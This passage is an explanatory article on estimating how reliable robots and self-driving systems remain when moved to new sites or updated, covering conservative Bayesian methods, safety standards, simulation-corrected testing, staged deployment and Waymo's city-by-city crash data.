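The decline happens because "I am 90% sure that B is no worse than A" can mean two things. The assessor might mean that settings like B are usually no worse than settings like A. If the robot then proves exceptionally reliable in A, she has less reason to think it is as reliable in B. Alternatively, she might mean that B is no worse however reliable the robot is in A. In that case, evidence that the robot is reliable in A always makes her more confident that it is reliable in B.

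Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call the stronger belief unconditional improvement. They show that under this belief, as the clean record in A grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in B approaches

φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − r)^n],

where n is the number of clean attempts in B. This is the simple formula with φ in place of θ. Before the first attempt in B it equals φ, so even an endless clean record in A can't make the assessor surer about B than she is that B is no worse.

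With the same values as before, an endless clean record in A and 200 clean attempts in B give a confidence of about 91.5%. Reaching 95% would take about 830 clean attempts in B, compared with 1,730 without the record from A. The stronger belief therefore reduces the new testing by about half, while the weaker one reduces it by at most 15% (both calculated from the formulas).

The stronger belief needs a reason that holds whatever the robot's true failure rate is. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives several examples, including a test environment that has the same kinds of demand as real use but a larger share of difficult ones. The depot in the earlier example could make this argument if it moved its robot from the line with many plastic packages to the one with mostly boxes. If plastic packages are harder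 for the robot than boxes, and it handles each kind as well as before, its failure rate must fall.

The assessor may still doubt whether those conditions hold. In particular, she may have misjudged which packages are difficult for a robot. The value of 1 − φ should measure that doubt.

In another example from Salako and colleagues, a standard industrial controller with a good record moves to a plant with fewer of the inputs that usually cause trouble. They accept only the weaker belief in this case, because the argument is about what is generally difficult for such controllers. Most moves of a robot between factories seem closer to this case. A manager may know that the new station has better lighting and fewer people nearby, but not that these differences help regardless of which faults the robot has.

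### Reusing a record after a software change

The same mathematics applies when the robot changes but the setting does not. A is then the old version and B the new one, and φ is the confidence that the update did not make the robot less reliable. Engineers have long used the failure history of older systems to assess new ones, typically for mechanical equipment and other hardware, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, but doing this for software is harder.

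Zhao and colleagues work through an example with cars. An earlier version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers, given the strong prior belief described above. The company then releases an update. How far the new version must drive before it reaches the same 95% depends on φ:

- If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further miles. The clean miles of both versions simply add up.
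- If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million.
- If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is more than twice what the old version originally needed, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety, based on its design, but her only belief about the new version is how it compares with the old. If she also had good evidence about the new design, she could state a separate belief about it and would need fewer miles.

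How sure someone can be about an update depends on what the engineers changed. Salako and colleagues discuss repairs to known faults, where φ should reflect how often similar repairs have made things worse. They also consider adding an independent safety monitor that can only trigger a safe action. The new system then fails dangerously only where the old one would have too, so the stronger belief is usually justified. They allow for rare exceptions. For example, a monitor that cuts the power to a humanoid could cause it to fall.

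Retraining a robot's policy gives weaker grounds for judging that the new setting is no worse, because it may change the robot's movements in situations the engineers did not intend to affect. If a supplier retrains the policy and also adds a monitor, the assessor should base φ on the two changes together, since the monitor may not catch every mistake the retraining introduces.

All these results assume that attempts are independent. Salako and Zhao find that if an assessor has some doubt about this, testing without failures can eventually lower her confidence. An assessor who is not confident enough before the test may therefore gain nothing from it, even if there are no failures.

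### Logs that do not say what failed

A record can also mislead a cautious assessor if it counts failures without describing them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies this problem for a monitor that watches a self-driving car's planned movements and decides whether to intervene. Intervening when there is no danger and allowing a dangerous movement both count as failures. A factory robot that has to stop when someone comes too close can make the same two mistakes.

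An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose a robot's monitor is either good or bad, and an assessor is 90% sure that it is good. A good monitor makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, and only 1% of its mistakes are missed dangers. A bad monitor makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions, and half of its mistakes are missed dangers. The log contains one mistake in 3,000 decisions.

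If the log does not record which kind of mistake it was, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 93% that the monitor is good. If the mistake was a needless stop, the probability is 96%. If it was a missed danger, the probability is 21%, because a good monitor almost never misses one. The 93% is an average that assumes the mistake was probably a needless stop. A cautious assessor should use 21% until somebody finds out what happened.

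Salako and Muhammad show that the error can be far larger in conservative Bayesian inference. They compare assessors who know the type of each failure with assessors who know only the total number of failures. The two groups reach the same conclusion while there are no failures. After one failure, both need more failure-free decisions to regain 95% confidence, but the number each group needs is very different.

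In one of their cases, the monitor makes a mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of mistake it was needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions, while one who knows only that something failed needs about a thousandth as many. The second assessor used the worst prior compatible with their beliefs, but the method guarantees a conservative result only with respect to the evidence it uses, and that evidence left out the type of failure.

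The gap can even be infinite. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor makes only one kind of mistake, then a single mistake of the other kind would show that this monitor isn't good. In the worst case, no amount of clean operation restores her confidence. She can avoid this result if she has evidence that good monitors occasionally make both kinds of mistake.

When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the lowest confidence for every combination of types and using the lowest of these. With two failures, the combinations are two needless stops, two missed dangers, or one of each. The result may be discouraging, but a factory can often improve it with little effort by reviewing video of the failures to identify their types. A published total of interventions has the same weakness as a log without types.

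Their numbers illustrate the method and should not be taken as targets for robots. The assumed failure rate of about one in 10 billion decisions is far lower than anyone has demonstrated for a factory robot. They also assume that whoever reviews a decision can tell whether the monitor was right. That is hard after an intervention, because nobody sees what would have happened without it.

### Proven-in-use rules

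Safety standards contain an older form of the same judgement, which engineers call "proven in use": a manufacturer can cite a component's good operating history as part of the case that it is safe. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts this history only under strict conditions, which Salako and colleagues summarise as requiring an identical system under identical conditions of use.

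In terms of the calculations above, the rule treats φ as 100% and counts the old attempts in full if nothing has changed, but ignores them if anything has. Salako and colleagues think this wastes evidence, because small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability. But the rule doesn't require anyone to estimate φ, so a manufacturer can't make a record count for more by being optimistic.

Few robot records would pass such a test for a new job. At Spartanburg, both the robot and its task are changing. Even at an identical station, a robot would be a different system if engineers had since retrained its policy. The test is easier to pass for parts of the robot that change less often, such as a brake or an emergency-stop circuit, if they work under the same loads as before.

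According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly for validating the most critical systems, but recognises that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate this way.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, also allows proven-in-use arguments. Salako and Muhammad list them among its requirements for software that predates a project, and say that the standard emphasises an explicit assessment of each safety-relevant element. European railways similarly accept a new system that is "globally at least equivalent" to an old one, and American regulators of medical devices require "substantial equivalence". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that none of these rules specifies how much the judgement of similarity should count once there is new evidence. In practice, they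 say, assessors often use all of the old record or none of it.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, instead sets objectives and leaves the developer to show how the product meets them (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). The developer does this in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that UL 4600 explicitly encourages evidence from operation. A robot maker could therefore include a factory record in its safety case for another site, but would have to argue that the record is relevant there. A stated φ, with the reasons for it, could be one step in that argument.

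### When the new setting is probably worse

The main objection to this approach is that φ is an opinion. Two assessors can choose 80% and 99% for the same two sites, which in the software update example is the difference between 170 million miles and 19 million. The assessor may also work for the company that wants to sell the robot.

Small differences in φ matter for robots too. In the example with settings A and B, if the assessor is 85% sure that B is no worse, instead of 90%, then under the weaker form of the belief no clean record in A, however long, would raise her guaranteed confidence above what the attempts in B alone provide. The record from A starts to help only when φ is above about 87% (these results are calculated from the stated beliefs).

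For some moves, nobody could honestly claim high confidence that the new setting is no worse. A robot that goes from a factory to a home will meet more varied objects, less predictable layouts, and children and pets within reach. The home is therefore probably worse, and with a low φ the factory record has no value. This is the right result, but it leaves the buyer without a reliability estimate for the move that makers of general-purpose robots most want to make.

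One could replace "no worse" with a weaker claim, such as "at most ten times worse". If that were certain, a robot would need a demonstrated failure rate below one in 10,000 at the factory to support a rate of one in 1,000 at home. By the rule of three, this would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure. But the factor of ten would need separate evidence, which the record of a robot behind a fence cannot provide.

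Defenders of the method reply that assessors make these judgements anyway, usually without writing them down. Salako and colleagues argue that people who state a judgement formally have to say exactly what they believe and why. Doing so can also reveal that two claims that sound alike support very different conclusions, as with the two meanings of "no worse". Salako and Muhammad add that formal methods of questioning experts are meant to make their judgements transparent and less biased, but do not claim that these methods uncover a single correct probability.

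This is a good reason to prefer a stated φ to an unstated one, but being open to challenge doesn't make a number accurate. To check its accuracy, someone would have to compare past judgements with what happened. For example, before each move to a new site, a robot maker could record how sure it was that the site would be no worse, and later measure whether the site was worse.

Such a track record would take time to build. Suppose a maker had moved robots to 20 sites and found that none was worse than the site before it. Even if those moves were a fair sample of future ones, the 95% lower bound on the share of moves to a site that is no worse would be only 86%. An assessor who used that bound as her φ in the example above would still be just below the point where the old record begins to help.

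## Adding simulation, targeted tests and staged deployment

If a buyer's record and judgement are too weak to support a claim about a new job, the buyer has to gather new evidence about that job. Real trials are the most direct evidence, but each one takes up a robot and someone to set up the scene and note the outcome. Engineers can learn more from real trials by combining them with simulated ones or concentrating on the conditions that matter most. They can also put the robot to work on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong.

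### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A simulator can run thousands of trials cheaply, but it will give the wrong failure rate if, for example, its plastic is less slippery than real plastic. Badithela and colleagues correct such errors with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. For a robot, the steps are:

- Draw many test environments at random from the target profile, each with its own object, position and lighting.
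- Recreate each environment in the simulator and record whether the policy fails there.
- Choose a few of the environments at random and run the real robot in them too. Each then has a pair of results, one real and one simulated.

Counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, the estimated failure rate is

simulated failure rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

In an example with invented numbers, the simulated robot fails in 10% of 2,000 environments. The real robot is also tested in 60 of them and fails in 12, while the simulated robot fails in 8 of the same 60. The simulator therefore underestimates the failure rate by an estimated 4/60, or 6.7 percentage points, and adding this to 10% gives an estimated real failure rate of 16.7%. This is below the 20% observed in the real tests because the simulator's results suggest that the 60 environments were harder than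 average.

One can get a confidence interval by calculating one interval for the simulated rate and another for the simulator's error, then adding their lower ends and their upper ends. If the intervals miss the true values at most 1% and 9% of the time, their sum misses at most 10% of the time. Badithela and colleagues also propose SureSim, which merges all the results into one weighted sample and usually gives a narrower interval. Both methods remain valid if the simulator is bad, but the interval may then be too wide to be useful.

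The margin of error depends mostly on whether the real and simulated robots fail in the same environments. If they failed together in 7 of the 60, the margin in the example would be about 8 percentage points, which would take about 98 trials to match with real trials alone. If they failed together in only 2, the margin would be about 13 points, which is worse than the 10 points from the 60 real trials alone. Subtracting a simulated result that has little to do with the real one adds noise. When real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation has to be above 0.5 for the simulator to help.

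### How many real trials the simulator saved

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photo. They evaluated two policies. One had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the same task with other objects. The other was π0, a general policy that they had trained further on seven objects. Each experiment used 60 pairs and gave partial credit for incomplete attempts.

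| Experiment | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

Removing one hard starting position eliminated the benefit. The simulator distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but could not predict which attempts from the easy positions would fail. The last row of the table may better represent a reliable factory robot, because the robot's few remaining failures may come from details the simulator leaves out.

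In the best case, the tomato policy, SureSim narrowed the 90% interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, which is still far too wide for a factory. More simulation could not have narrowed it much further, because the 60 pairs give only a rough estimate of the simulator's error.

This limit removes most of the benefit of simulation when failures are rare. A real robot's failure rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the share of environments where the real robot fails and the simulated one succeeds. If 60 pairs contain no such miss, the miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. A million simulated trials without a failure would therefore support a bound of only about 5%. Reducing the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs, which is as many real attempts as testing without a simulator would require.

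The pairs also have to come from the target profile. Suppose a simulator gives the right failure rates for the depot's boxes and bags, but gives 2% for clear plastic when the real rate is 10% (the 2% is invented). On the old line, where 0.5% of packages are plastic, it underestimates the overall failure rate by only 0.04 percentage points. On the new line, where 20% are plastic, it gives an overall rate of 1.24%. Adding the 0.04-point correction from the old line's pairs raises this to 1.28%, but the true rate is 2.84%.

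Badithela and colleagues met this requirement only approximately. They took their extra simulated objects from a public collection, after removing objects unlike the real ones. If the remaining objects were still easier or harder than the 120 real ones, the estimates would be biased.

### Simulators learned from video

Building a physics simulator for every site takes a lot of work. Badithela and colleagues suggest that learned video models could eventually replace these simulators. Such a model takes a camera image and a sequence of robot movements and generates a video of what would happen next. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called HF-WM, trained on about 45,000 recordings of robots and 83,000 of people.

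HF-WM was used to evaluate six policies that had each attempted the same 90 real-world sessions. For each session, HF-WM generated a video from the first image and the policy's movements, and the language model GPT-5 classified the video as a success or a failure. Across the six policies, the estimated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

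This is good evidence that HF-WM can rank policies whose success rates differ widely. But a high correlation across policies does not show that an evaluator can measure a small failure probability. An evaluator that reported exactly half of every policy's failure rate would still have a perfect correlation. The average error of 2.4 percentage points is more informative, and it is eight times a failure rate of 0.3%.

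Occasional misclassifications also matter much more for a reliable robot. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator catches every real failure but classifies 2% of successes as failures. The measured failure rate would be about 2.3% for a robot that fails 0.3% of the time and 2.6% for one that fails 0.6% of the time. For a policy that often fails, false failures and missed failures can cancel out, so the total can look accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The 90 sessions were also too few to test performance on rare failures, since a policy with a 0.3% failure rate would have about a 76% chance of completing all 90 without failing.

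Video models can also be biased towards success, because most robot recordings show successful attempts. Tu and colleagues measured how far the movements in generated videos differed from those the model had received. HF-WM, which had extra training on deliberately altered movements, had an error of 0.328 on successful attempts and 0.336 on failed ones. For OSCAR, the next-best model, the error rose from 0.445 on successful attempts to 0.712 on failed ones.

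HF-WM's test also used movements from past sessions. A buyer evaluating a robot for a new site has no such movements, so the policy would have to react to the generated images, and errors in those images could affect what it did next. Prediction-powered inference could correct a video model's average error as it does a physics simulator's, but it would need real trials from the new site and would have the same limit for rare failures.

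### Choosing which trials to run

Real trials reduce uncertainty most when they cover conditions that are common in the new job but rare in the record, especially if the robot often fails in them. At the depot, clear plastic makes up 20% of the new line but only 50 of the 10,000 recorded attempts. Suppose staff run 200 more attempts with plastic and the robot again fails on 10% of them. The margin of error for the new line would fall from 1.7 percentage points to about 0.8, more than it would after another 10,000 attempts on the old line.

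One more attempt in condition c reduces the variance of the estimate by about

Q(c)² × f(c) × [1 − f(c)] / n(c)²,

where n(c) is the number of attempts already made in that condition. Before the extra trials, one more attempt with plastic would reduce the variance about 400 times as much as one more attempt with a bag. The formula needs a rough guess at f(c), which testers can update as results come in.

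Testers then have to weight the results by the new job's mix of conditions. With the 200 extra attempts, the depot's log contains 53 failures in 10,200 attempts, or 0.52%, which does not match either line's failure rate. But the failure rate with plastic remains 10%, so weighting each condition's failure rate by its share of the new line still gives 2.84%.

This works only if the testers choose plastic packages at random. If they pick the most crumpled ones, they will overestimate the failure rate for plastic, and they can't correct it without knowing how common crumpled packages are. They should also test conditions they expect to be easy, with enough trials that one unlucky failure doesn't change the estimate much. If they tried only ten boxes, one such failure would add 4 percentage points to an estimate based on the new trials.

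*Testing Service Robots in the Field*, by Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, describes a company that both searches for failures and measures how often they occur. Kelo makes a mobile robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps. Two or three times a week, an engineer looked for ways to make it fail in real buildings. The team added useful cases from these sessions to its endurance tests, which ran full-time for a week. The exploratory sessions could reveal a dangerous condition that nobody had thought of, but their failure rate was a poor measure of how often the robot would fail in normal use, because the engineer was trying to cause failures.

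Changing the test conditions can reveal large weaknesses in a policy. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the lighting, camera viewpoint and instructions while policies performed delicate tasks. The best policy at grasping a specified part of an object succeeded in 80% of normal trials, but in only 15% under severe lighting changes and 55% under changes of viewpoint. On another task, two policies succeeded in 85% and 79% of normal trials. Under severe lighting changes, one still succeeded in 83% of trials, while the other fell to 11%.

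Changing the instruction hurt performance even more. When Xu and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different part of the object, such as the body of a bottle instead of its cap, none of the five policies they tested ever succeeded.

Predictive red-teaming tries to forecast, before anyone runs a policy, which environmental changes will make it fail. In work cited by Badithela and colleagues, its rankings of these changes correlated strongly with real results. A good ranking is enough for choosing tests, even if the predicted failure rates are wrong.

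The network that Anwar and colleagues trained to predict a policy's results on different tasks can also help testers choose the next experiment. The task whose outcome is hardest to predict may hardly matter to the buyer, so testers also need to consider how much of the work each task makes up. Suppose one task makes up 1% of the work and fails half the time, while another makes up 40% and fails 2% of the time. If both have been tried equally often, one more trial of the common task would reduce the variance of the estimated overall failure rate about 125 times as much as one more trial of the rare task.

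The same weighting works when testers use a simulator to make rare dangers more frequent. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have tested self-driving cars this way, but that such approaches typically need detailed data or validated models. If nobody knows how often a dangerous scenario occurs at a site, testers can find a failure but can't tell how much it adds to the failure rate.

### Expanding on the strength of safe operation

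Serious safety events may be too rare to measure before a robot starts work. In such cases, companies often start on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation a clean record supports. They call the process confidence bootstrapping. They ask how likely the system is to get through a limited further period without a mishap, such as an injury, rather than whether its failure rate is low enough.

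Let P be an assessor's prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Suppose it has made T attempts without one and will now make k times as many. If a faulty system has a mishap with probability q per attempt, the probability of no mishap in the further period is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

Because q is unknown, Bishop and his coauthors use conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest probability of no mishap in the next period that any q could give. The worst case is an intermediate q, because a very faulty system would probably have had a mishap already and a nearly faultless one would probably get through the next period too. If P is 90% and the next period is five times as long as the clean record, the probability of no mishap is at least 94%.

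The table gives the prior confidence needed for several further periods, from their results.

| Further operation, as a multiple of the clean record | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Over long periods, most of the confidence comes from the prior belief. Someone who is 92% sure that a system has no dangerous fault is already at least 92% sure that it will run for any period without a dangerous failure. The clean record raises this to only 95% for a further period five times as long as the record. The record adds much more confidence when the further period is short. An assessor who starts only 50% sure that the system has no dangerous fault can reach 95% confidence for a further period one-fifth as long as the record.

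The multiple refers to the amount of operation, so a growing fleet reaches the limit sooner. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, without a mishap. With a prior confidence of 92%, this record supports another 600 vehicle-months at 95% confidence. Five vehicles would take ten years to reach that limit. If the company adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will reach it in about ten months, though safe operation during that time extends the limit. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the limit stays at least 15 months away.

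The calculation assumes the probability of a mishap stays the same, so neither the system nor its use may change unless someone can show that the change does no harm. Past operation must also sample the same conditions as future operation. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, against using summer driving to predict safety in winter.

It is also hard to believe that a learned policy has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues do not expect this belief to be justified for self-driving cars on public roads, but they find it more plausible for a simple, thoroughly verified safety monitor on a machine in a controlled place, such as a factory or mine. A robot maker could therefore apply the argument to a monitor that stops the robot when someone comes close, if stopping is always safe.

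For more complex systems, an assessor can start from a belief that the mishap rate is very low rather than zero. In another of the paper's examples, she is 80% sure that a test car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence of no accident in the next period. Under the table's method, that period can be about three times as long as the car's accident-free operation so far. The method treats the very low rate as zero, which is a good approximation for the first 100 car-months at 10,000 kilometres a month, because a car at the limit would have only about a 1% chance of an accident over that distance.

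A mishap invalidates the argument because it disproves the belief that the system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues consider it reasonable to lose all confidence after an early mishap, because an acceptably safe system should not have had one yet. The method is therefore unsuitable for ordinary failures such as dropped parts, which factory operators expect and can count.

### Waymo's new cities

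A clean record supports continued operation under the same conditions, but moving to a new place changes those conditions. Waymo's driverless taxis have been expanding to new places for longer than general-purpose robots have. As of June 2024, they had driven 15.4 million miles in Phoenix, 5.9 million in San Francisco, 855,000 in Los Angeles and 14,000 in Austin, according to The Verge Today.

Austin therefore contributed less than 0.1% of the miles. Even if the cars had not crashed there, the upper bound on their crash rate in Austin would have been about one in 4,700 miles. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, it would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that the cars did better than human drivers in a new city. For serious-injury crashes, it would take about 14 million miles without one. (These figures are calculated from Waymo's overall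 benchmarks, while the true benchmark differs between cities.)

After its first million miles without a human driver, Waymo (2023) argued that its cars were safe by citing its crash record, reconstructions of fatal crashes, and tests of how well the cars avoided collisions. On its safety website, Waymo now describes the crash data as "retrospective validation" and says it uses a separate methodology to judge whether the cars are ready. Outsiders can learn from the crash record how a move to a new city turned out, but not whether Waymo had good reason to make the move.

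CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that Waymo added detailed figures for Austin to its data through September 2025. Atlanta first appeared in Waymo's June 2026 analysis. In the latest record, through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. That record covers 270 million miles, up from 127 million through September 2025. More than half of the miles are therefore recent, and the average reflects recent operation more than the cars' first months in each city.

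Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The data therefore can't show how the cars would perform on roads it hasn't mapped.

Some failures also don't count as crashes. The Verge Today describes a report that a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in early March 2026. According to the article, such incidents rarely appear in the data Waymo must report to the federal government. A low crash rate over any number of miles would not have ruled out this failure, because a car can cause harm without hitting anything.

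A robot could stop in front of a fire exit and still have a perfect log because it had never dropped a part. Staged tests with a blocked exit or an emergency vehicle can reveal such problems before a real emergency, but someone first has to include them among the failures that matter.

### Moving a robot in steps

The safest way to move a robot to a new job is to change one kind of condition at a time. At Spartanburg, BMW could run Figure 03 at the old loading station, then give it the sorting job behind the same barriers, and only then let people work closer to it. If failures increased after a step, engineers would know which change to investigate first. Ortega and colleagues describe a similar progression in Kelo's tests, which ranged from a stationary robot detecting partly hidden people, through cases where the people or the robot moved, to the full disinfection job.

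Tests that change one condition at a time can miss problems that appear only in combination, such as trouble with plastic at night. The robot therefore also needs a small trial under all the new conditions at once before the factory expands its use.

The factory should decide in advance when to expand and when to stop. Suppose it requires 300 attempts in a row without a failure, as evidence of a failure rate below 1%, but restarts the count after every failure. A robot that fails 1.5% of the time would still pass after about 6,100 attempts on average, which takes about ten days at one attempt a minute for ten hours a day. A better rule would be to expand only if the robot fails no more than twice in a fixed run of 630 attempts, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. If it fails a third time, the factory should stop the trial and find the cause before trying again.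 A serious safety event should stop the trial immediately.

Each new setting also needs its own count of attempts and failures. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components such as those in self-driving cars, keeps a separate failure probability for each situation. A factory can still use its old record to form expectations about a new station, through a hierarchical model or a stated judgement that the new station is no worse, but it should not add the attempts together. If a robot failed 33 times in 10,000 attempts at its old station and 15 times in its first 500 at the new one (the figures for the new station are invented), the combined failure rate would be 0.46%, even though the rate at the new station was 3%. The failures at the new station would have triggered the stopping rule long before the fifteenth.
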